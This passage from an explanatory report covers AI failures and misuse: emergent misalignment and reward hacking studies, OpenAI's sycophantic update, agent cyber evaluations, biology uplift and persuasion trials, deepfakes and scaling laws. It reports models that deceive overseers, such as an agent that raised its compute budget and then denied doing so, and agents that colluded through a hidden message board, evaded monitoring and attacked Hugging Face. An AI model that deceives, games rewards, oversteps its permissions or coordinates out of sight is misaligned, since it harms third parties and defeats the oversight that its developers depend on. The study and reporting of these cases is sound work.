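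In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and tested how far the effect extends. They had a model write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and produced a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

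Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice, and developers are less likely to notice subtle errors when checking a data set.

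Safety training didn't protect the model either. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, that version gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version was after the same fine-tuning.

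One explanation is that the wrong answers contain traces of a malicious writer, which the model copies. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They gave inaccurate answers high scores. Broad misalignment appeared again in many of the areas, so scores alone were enough to produce it. They concluded that the general pattern is probably already present in the model and easy for training to switch on.

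Wang and colleagues then looked for that pattern inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each usually active for a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the ten that made it most misaligned. Weakening the same features in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. The most powerful feature represents what they call a "toxic persona". On this account, training on bad car advice makes the model more like a character who gives bad advice and also behaves badly in other ways.

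The account also helps explain why the damage is easy to undo. After a model had been trained on insecure code, further training on 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misalignment fully. The toxic feature sometimes became more active before the researchers' questions drew out any misaligned answers, so a developer could use it as an early warning. Unlike the warning signals for new abilities, this one comes from a model of commercial size, but Wang and colleagues found it only after they knew which failure to look for.

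Most of these experiments used artificial data, and ordinary mistakes have milder effects. When Wang and colleagues trained on human-written answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained one had become slightly incoherent. Reward hacking on real coding tasks didn't make a model broadly malicious, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. In a more worrying result from Anthropic, summarised by Rogero, learning to reward hack sharply increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human preferences removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked the model only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

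Anthropic also found a partial remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this exercise. The model still exploits the flaws, but it is now following instructions, and it is less likely to misbehave in other ways. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later research found gaps in the protection.

Studies from 2026 show that emergent misalignment still occurs in newer models, but unevenly. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned four families of models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba, on insecure code and on matching secure code. It sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, and alignment scores fell after the insecure training in all four families. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied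 from question to question. The model's internal activity on the questions before the narrow training partly predicted which ones would go badly. That is some progress towards a forecast, although someone has to write the questions first.

#### The sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

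OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how a model update increased sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward could favour agreement over accuracy. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

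The update passed its tests, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had checked mathematics, coding, general conversation and personality. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It had also run an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. The users with the new version appeared to like it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of the release process.

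Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concern was mainly about tone and style, and none named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good test results and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, then restored the older version over the next day or so.

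The A/B test could not have caught the failure because, like the new reward, it largely measured user approval. If training makes a model better at winning approval, the model will do well on such a test whether or not its answers serve users. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the measurements look good.

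#### How a habit spread between models

A less serious case shows that such side effects can also pass from one model to the next. With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Engineers had trained a reward to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, that reward scored answers with these creatures higher than answers to the same problem without them.

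The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the engineers had applied the reward only when those instructions were present. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which made the habit stronger. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, and it developed the same habit even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

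Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. An equally subtle shift in how readily a model agrees with a worried patient, for example, would be harder to notice and could spread in the same way. OpenAI found the goblin habit because users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and a safety researcher happened to suggest adding the two words to its checks.

### New kinds of input and output

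When developers add sound or images to a text model, they add failures that have no equivalent in text, and years of experience with chatbots do little to help developers predict them. A text model can insult someone or get a fact wrong, but a model that produces speech can also imitate that person's voice.

A minor fault in a text model can become impersonation in a model that produces speech. OpenAI reported in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o that the model had imitated a user's voice without being asked to. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to continue conversations. Text models sometimes write the user's next line as well as their own, which is a nuisance. A model that handles sound may make the same mistake in the user's voice, because the recording of that voice is part of what the model is continuing.

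Images raise a similar problem because they contain information that the user may not have meant to share or ask about. A photograph of a colleague may show their face, workplace and apparent age, while the words "my colleague" reveal little about who they are. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini lists two risks of image input. The first is that the model will identify a person in a photograph. The second is *ungrounded inference*, OpenAI's term for answering a question that the picture doesn't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people is more dangerous.

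Both o3 and o4-mini nearly always refused straightforward requests to identify people or make ungrounded inferences, as OpenAI wanted. When testers tried to get round the refusals, o3 refused to identify people 95% of the time and o4-mini 88%, against 77% for the older o1. When testers did the same for ungrounded inferences, o3 refused 92% of the time, but o4-mini refused only 81%, slightly less than o1. The newer models did better than o1 in three of these four comparisons, so more ability with images didn't simply mean more failures. However, OpenAI could run these tests because it already knew about the two risks. Both models could also crop and alter images and search the web while reasoning, and tests of a single refusal may miss what a model can work out over several such steps.

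Image systems can also use information that their makers never noticed. Rogero recalls a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The system was narrow and trained without reinforcement learning, so the weakness is older than general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model that takes in text, sound and images can use many more such accidental clues, and its developers have more places to look for them.

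### Long tasks, wide permissions and many agents

A person usually reads each of a chatbot's answers before anything else happens, but an agent may take hundreds of steps without anyone checking. If each step independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the agent's limits, a 500-step task would include at least one such step about 39% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because an early mistake changes later choices. The number of situations an agent can reach therefore grows much faster than the number of steps, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

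The harm an agent can do by acting wrongly depends on its permissions. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave o3 or o4-mini the task of training another model with a budget of 100 computing credits, too few for the job, and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500, which it could not have done without access to the budget settings. When a simulated administrator later asked about the unusual spending, the agent falsely said that it had kept to 100. Apollo uses strong prompts to push a model towards its goal, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it would.

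Running many agents together adds a further problem, because they can pass on what they find. If 1,200 agents each attempt a task once, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a loophole, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will find it. If the agents are isolated, probably only one or two will cheat, but if they can share messages, all 1,200 may soon know how. A developer who has tested one agent thoroughly, or even two together, has also seen little of what the group might do, since 1,200 agents can form nearly 720,000 different pairs.

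#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at computer intrusion broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and the data sets used to test them. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

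METR's investigators Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). The investigators judged that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Either way, the attack came from pursuing a high score, which had also led o3 to tamper with a clock.

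Several assumptions had failed by then, including that the agents couldn't communicate. According to Rogero, who cites a conference talk by Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, OpenAI's models had been passing messages through an internal system for over two months, and had gained administrator rights on it, before a crash in early July alerted the company. OpenAI withdrew those rights, repaired the weaknesses the agents had used and continued training, assuming it had fixed the problem. Within days, the agents were communicating through the same system again, and the attack on Hugging Face followed soon after.

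In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the outside evaluator METR said that OpenAI had detected and disclosed a number of bad tendencies in the model, and took this as a reassuring sign that the company would catch more dangerous ones. If Rogero's dates are right, the unauthorised messages were already being exchanged when METR published the report. However, METR was referring partly to OpenAI's monitoring of models used inside the company, which may not have covered the agents under test. METR also warned, aptly it now seems, that if later models showed fewer bad tendencies, they might have learned to evade detection.

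Another assumption was about what the models could do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that in cybersecurity tests the models could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened systems. These may not have been the models involved in July, so the incident doesn't prove the statement wrong. But testing one model alone couldn't have shown what hundreds of cooperating agents could do, and a company's ordinary defences may be weaker than those of a target built to be hard to attack.

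#### The incidents at Anthropic

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

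Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so human error played a direct part. An evaluation of hacking skill asks a model to behave like an attacker, so it is safe only if the model can't reach anyone outside the exercise. Anthropic had relied on a boundary that did not exist, and checking the test environment would have prevented the failure. OpenAI's agents got past boundaries that the company had put in place and then repaired. Preventing that kind of failure also requires developers to anticipate what a large group of capable agents may try.

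Both companies were testing for dangerous abilities when the harm occurred. Developers can no longer assume that testing agents with these abilities before release is safe.

### Which failures had people predicted?

Researchers had predicted reward hacking as a general type of failure for years. Rogero points to a collection of examples that Krakovna and colleagues published at DeepMind in 2020. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. In another, a human judge scored a robot hand on whether it appeared to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera. Anyone who knew these cases could have expected more capable systems to exploit the scoring of more serious tasks. But no one could have predicted from them that about 700 agents would attack an outside company in July 2026.

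A broad prediction such as "AI systems will exploit flaws in their rewards" deserves only limited credit, because so many events would fulfil it. It becomes useful when someone can turn it into a test. OpenAI was close to doing this for sycophancy. Its published guidelines already discouraged the behaviour, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, and it could have tested for sycophancy before launching the GPT-4o update. But the company did not foresee that several apparently good changes would combine to make that update sycophantic.

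METR's June report also contained a more specific warning about the risk from interacting agents. It mentions incidents in which a model had tried to instruct another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. This was small-scale cooperation between agents against their overseers, a few weeks before the July attack. A reader could reasonably have worried about larger groups, but would have had no basis for predicting the date, the number of agents or the target.

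Emergent misalignment was the least foreseen of these failures. Some researchers had worried that training with flawed rewards could produce more general bad behaviour, but few would have guessed that training a model on insecure code or poor advice about cars would lead it to recommend bank robbery. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, which built GPT-4o, call the result surprising. They suggest it was hard to predict because people describe the training by its subject, such as code or cars, while the model may learn something about the kind of character who would give such answers.

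## How do general abilities turn into means of misuse?

Misuse, unlike those failures, requires a malicious user. The model supplies what that user lacks, though usually nobody trained it for that purpose. For example, a model that can find mistakes in a program can help a programmer fix them or help a thief break in. Abilities with both legitimate and harmful uses are called *dual-use*.

Every project, harmful or not, is limited by what it lacks most, whether that is expertise, hours of skilled work, money, materials or a way to reach people. A developer who trains a model to do ordinary work may unintentionally help criminals overcome that limit. For example, a model that writes fluent letters in any language for companies can also write them for fraudsters whose bad grammar used to give them away.

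*Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means available. A chatbot that repeats the first page of a web search gives no uplift to anyone who can search the web. Uplift also depends on the person. An expert may learn nothing from a model's explanation but gain a lot from having it do a week's work overnight.

Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of finding out how to do something and, knowing that, a 5% chance of carrying it out, so the overall chance of success is 2.5%. A model that answers every question perfectly would raise this only to 5%, while one that does the practical part perfectly would raise it to 50%. A model can also help without improving the odds of each attempt, if an attempt then takes so little money or effort that someone can try a thousand times.

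### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that lack of access to knowledge seldom holds criminals back, since libraries and search engines already offer more than most of them can use. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined past weapons programmes and concluded that much of the difficulty was in managing teams and acquiring hands-on skill, which people mostly learn by working alongside each other. Written instructions convey this *tacit knowledge* poorly, so a model that writes better instructions might change little.

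Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), at the research organisation RAND, had teams plan a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. However, the exercise tested only planning, and the models dated from 2023.

The sceptics' argument is about knowledge, but current models do more than supply it. If a project is held back by a lack of skilled computer work, a model may be able to do that work itself. The argument should therefore hold better for projects in the physical world than for those that consist of code, conversation or pictures.

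### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them laboratory technique, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

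Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed. So few people finished that the trial couldn't establish whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

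More detailed measures suggest that AI helped modestly. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers estimated from all five tasks that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

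Some details of the trial favour the sceptics. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because beginners learn manual technique better by watching than by reading. The models often made errors in the most technical planning, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice them. The group with AI became less confident in the models during the trial, while the group without it became more convinced that AI would have helped.

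In some kinds of laboratory work, however, tacit knowledge may be a lower barrier than people assume. The researchers had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners with only the internet managed it.

A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the researchers provided, and join the separate steps into one project. Better advice from a model wouldn't remove these obstacles. But the models dated from mid-2025, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Better models, or people more skilled at using them, might produce more uplift. The trial also didn't measure how much a trained biologist would gain. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models, so the best evidence concerns systems that their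 developers have since replaced several times.

### Breaking into computers

A computer intruder does nearly all of the work at a keyboard, so a model can do more of it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* introduced it as a general-purpose language model that was "strikingly capable" at computer security. In a passage that Claw Times quotes, Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these capabilities, and that they had "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

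*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own wording is narrower and leaves open how much security material the training included. It is still plausible that the model's security ability came from general programming skill, because finding a security flaw takes much the same skills as finding any other bug. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of bugs in widely used software, 99% of them still unpatched. Anthropic gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their software before such models became widely available.

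The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these skills on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder network, Zero Energy.

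| Simulated network | Model and month of AISI's report in 2026 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version), May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version), May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
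| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route for the models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

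AISI's simulation was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and that a setup error placed the models further inside the network than it intended. The simulation also had no security staff to notice the intrusion and respond. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

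Tests on real products show a similar improvement between the same generations of model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation in which models attempted security challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%.

All these tests measure what a model can do alone, rather than uplift, which is how much it would help a human attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that AISI did not measure uplift. A person steering the model might get further than the model alone. An expert who could already break in might mainly save time.

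#### Attacks outside the laboratory

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. The operators told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing, a deception that is hard to catch because professional testers make the same requests. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its results. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for them to verify the account.

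A year later, attackers seem to have needed less human help. Otto (2026) describes tools that worked quickly but left conspicuous traces in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The same month, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available program that uses a language model to automate several stages of an attack. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*, the FBI said people with limited technical expertise could use it against several organisations at once. The FBI also described attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which intruders stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

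US officials suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX against several government agencies, though China denies involvement. The FBI did not connect the program to those breaches in its warning, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. The evidence that attacks of this type are common is firmer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

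CISA also stressed that the tools don't necessarily create new kinds of attack but let people use existing techniques faster and on a larger scale, according to Fakti.bg's *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI*. This supports the sceptics' premise but not their conclusion, because many attackers lacked enough skilled people to apply these known techniques to hundreds of targets.

Misuse also depends on access to a capable model. A company can refuse harmful requests and watch for abuse when a model runs on its own computers, but anyone can download an *open-weight* model and try to remove its safeguards. On AISI's simulated networks, the best open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading models, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI considers this comparison weaker than its others because it rests on few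 scenarios. If that estimate is about right, a restricted release gives defenders months rather than years to prepare.

Defenders can use the same abilities. When AISI had several models search its own systems for weaknesses, each found something worth fixing. One basic commercial alarm system failed to flag any of the models' activity. But once defenders find a flaw, they still have to repair it on every affected machine, while an intruder may need only one unrepaired machine.

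### Persuasion

Human persuaders can borrow arguments from anywhere, but they are limited in how fast they can type and how many conversations they can hold at once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 participants over 18,978 conversations.

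In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either a person or a model, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average shift towards the proposal compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
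|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 12.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had good reason to try hard. They had chosen the topics themselves, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

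The AI's advantage came from volume. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

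The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

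Someone who wants to mislead the public could therefore replace skilled persuaders with a model and hold far more conversations, but people's attention would still be the bottleneck. The participants were paid volunteers, and their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than most people would give a stranger who messages them about politics. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the experiments can't show whether AI would beat a trusted friend. They also don't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day.

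### Voices and images

Misuse of voices and images depends little on access to knowledge. Imitating a particular person's voice once required a talent for mimicry, and now requires a recording and a cloning program. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the original for the same person about 80% of the time. They identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, not far above guessing.

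Fraudsters pretended to be relatives in trouble long before AI, but voice cloning makes the trick more convincing. It is uncertain how common these scams are. In a 2023 survey of about 7,000 people in seven countries by the security company McAfee, 10% said a voice-cloning scam had targeted them. However, McAfee sells protection against fraud, and victims may not know whether they heard a clone or an actor. The fraudster also still has to get the money, which gives the victim a chance to hang up and call the relative back.

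Better data exist on fake intimate images. Making a convincing one used to take time and skill with editing software, but "nudify" apps need only an ordinary photograph. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*; 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images. In a 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, 6% said someone had made deepfake nudes of them. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show an increase.

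The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The charity can count only what its analysts find, but more thorough searching is unlikely to explain so large an increase. People with editing skills could make fake images before AI tools existed, but far more people can make them now, and an offender who has a photograph and a working app faces few practical obstacles.

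Models can also help people misuse genuine photographs. Skilled hobbyists have long been able to work out where someone took a picture, and a model lets a stalker do the same without practice. Grainge and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media. There seem to be no good figures for how often stalkers use models this way. Stalkers still need a picture that shows enough of the surroundings, but many people publish such pictures.

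## Can past trends predict what the next models will be able to do?

How soon fraudsters and hackers get better tools depends partly on how fast models improve. Forecasters usually estimate this by extending the trend in past results. No single trend links a developer's budget to a harmful ability, so a forecaster has to estimate how much computing power will go into the next model, how far that will lower its training loss, what test scores it will then reach, and what someone could do in practice with a model that scores that well. Each estimate adds its own error.

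### From computing power to training loss

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used in its training. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this equation to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so some loss, *E*, remains however large the model becomes. The other two terms are the avoidable loss from having too small a model and too little text. The researchers estimated *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* from their data.

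Training takes roughly *C* = 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power must choose between a bigger model and more text. For a developer who always picks the best mix, the equation reduces to *L* = *E* + *k*/*C*<sup>*γ*</sup>, where *k* is another constant and *γ* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*). Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates of 0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β* make *γ* about 0.15. At that value, ten times as much computing power removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, and removing 30% of what is left takes another tenfold increase. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later refitted the equation and got a *γ* closer to 0.18, which means a tenfold increase removes about 34%.

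Forecasts of a model's loss, its error in predicting text, from the computing power used to train it have a good record. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that engineers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. These forecasts work if the models' design and data stay similar. They also require guessing how much computing power a company will buy, which depends on investors, chip factories and electricity supply.

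However, the law covers only pre-training, so it leaves out any gains from post-training or from computation when the model is used. Reinforcement learning can make a base model much better at mathematics without changing the loss in the equation, so a forecast made in 2023 from loss alone would not have predicted the reasoning systems.

Progress during reinforcement learning may also be predictable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) found that success on practice problems rises along an S-shaped curve as training continues. They used an earlier part of a 100,000-chip-hour run to predict its outcome. But the level at which the curve flattens depends on the training recipe, so a developer who changes the recipe needs a new curve. Outsiders rarely know the recipe.

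### From loss to test scores

A lower loss usually brings better scores, but the relation differs from test to test, and some scores jump suddenly. According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, engineers accurately predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But a trend reversed on another test in the report, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when luck made it turn out otherwise. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones for several generations, so extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

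Forecasting is also harder for outsiders because companies seldom publish a model's loss or training budget. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used the published scores of about 100 existing models, without training any of their own. Models that do well on one standard test tend to do well on others, so a single number for general capability accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores between models, and three numbers accounted for about 97%.

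Within a family of models, such as successive sizes of Meta's Llama, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Some families reached higher numbers than others with the same computing power. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating general capability to scores on a harder test, and used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do. They could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler, non-agent tests.

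The method works for an ability that improves along with general capability and that some existing models already show a little. It would work less well for an ability that a developer trains on purpose. For instance, a company that builds thousands of practice exercises in computer intrusion could make its model far better at intrusion than the model's scores in history and physics suggest.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

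A test score such as 70% is hard to interpret, and once leading models approach 100%, the test can't register further progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper that METR published in 2025, proposed a different unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluators estimate it:

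1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from checks of the task.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length.
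4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The fitted curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

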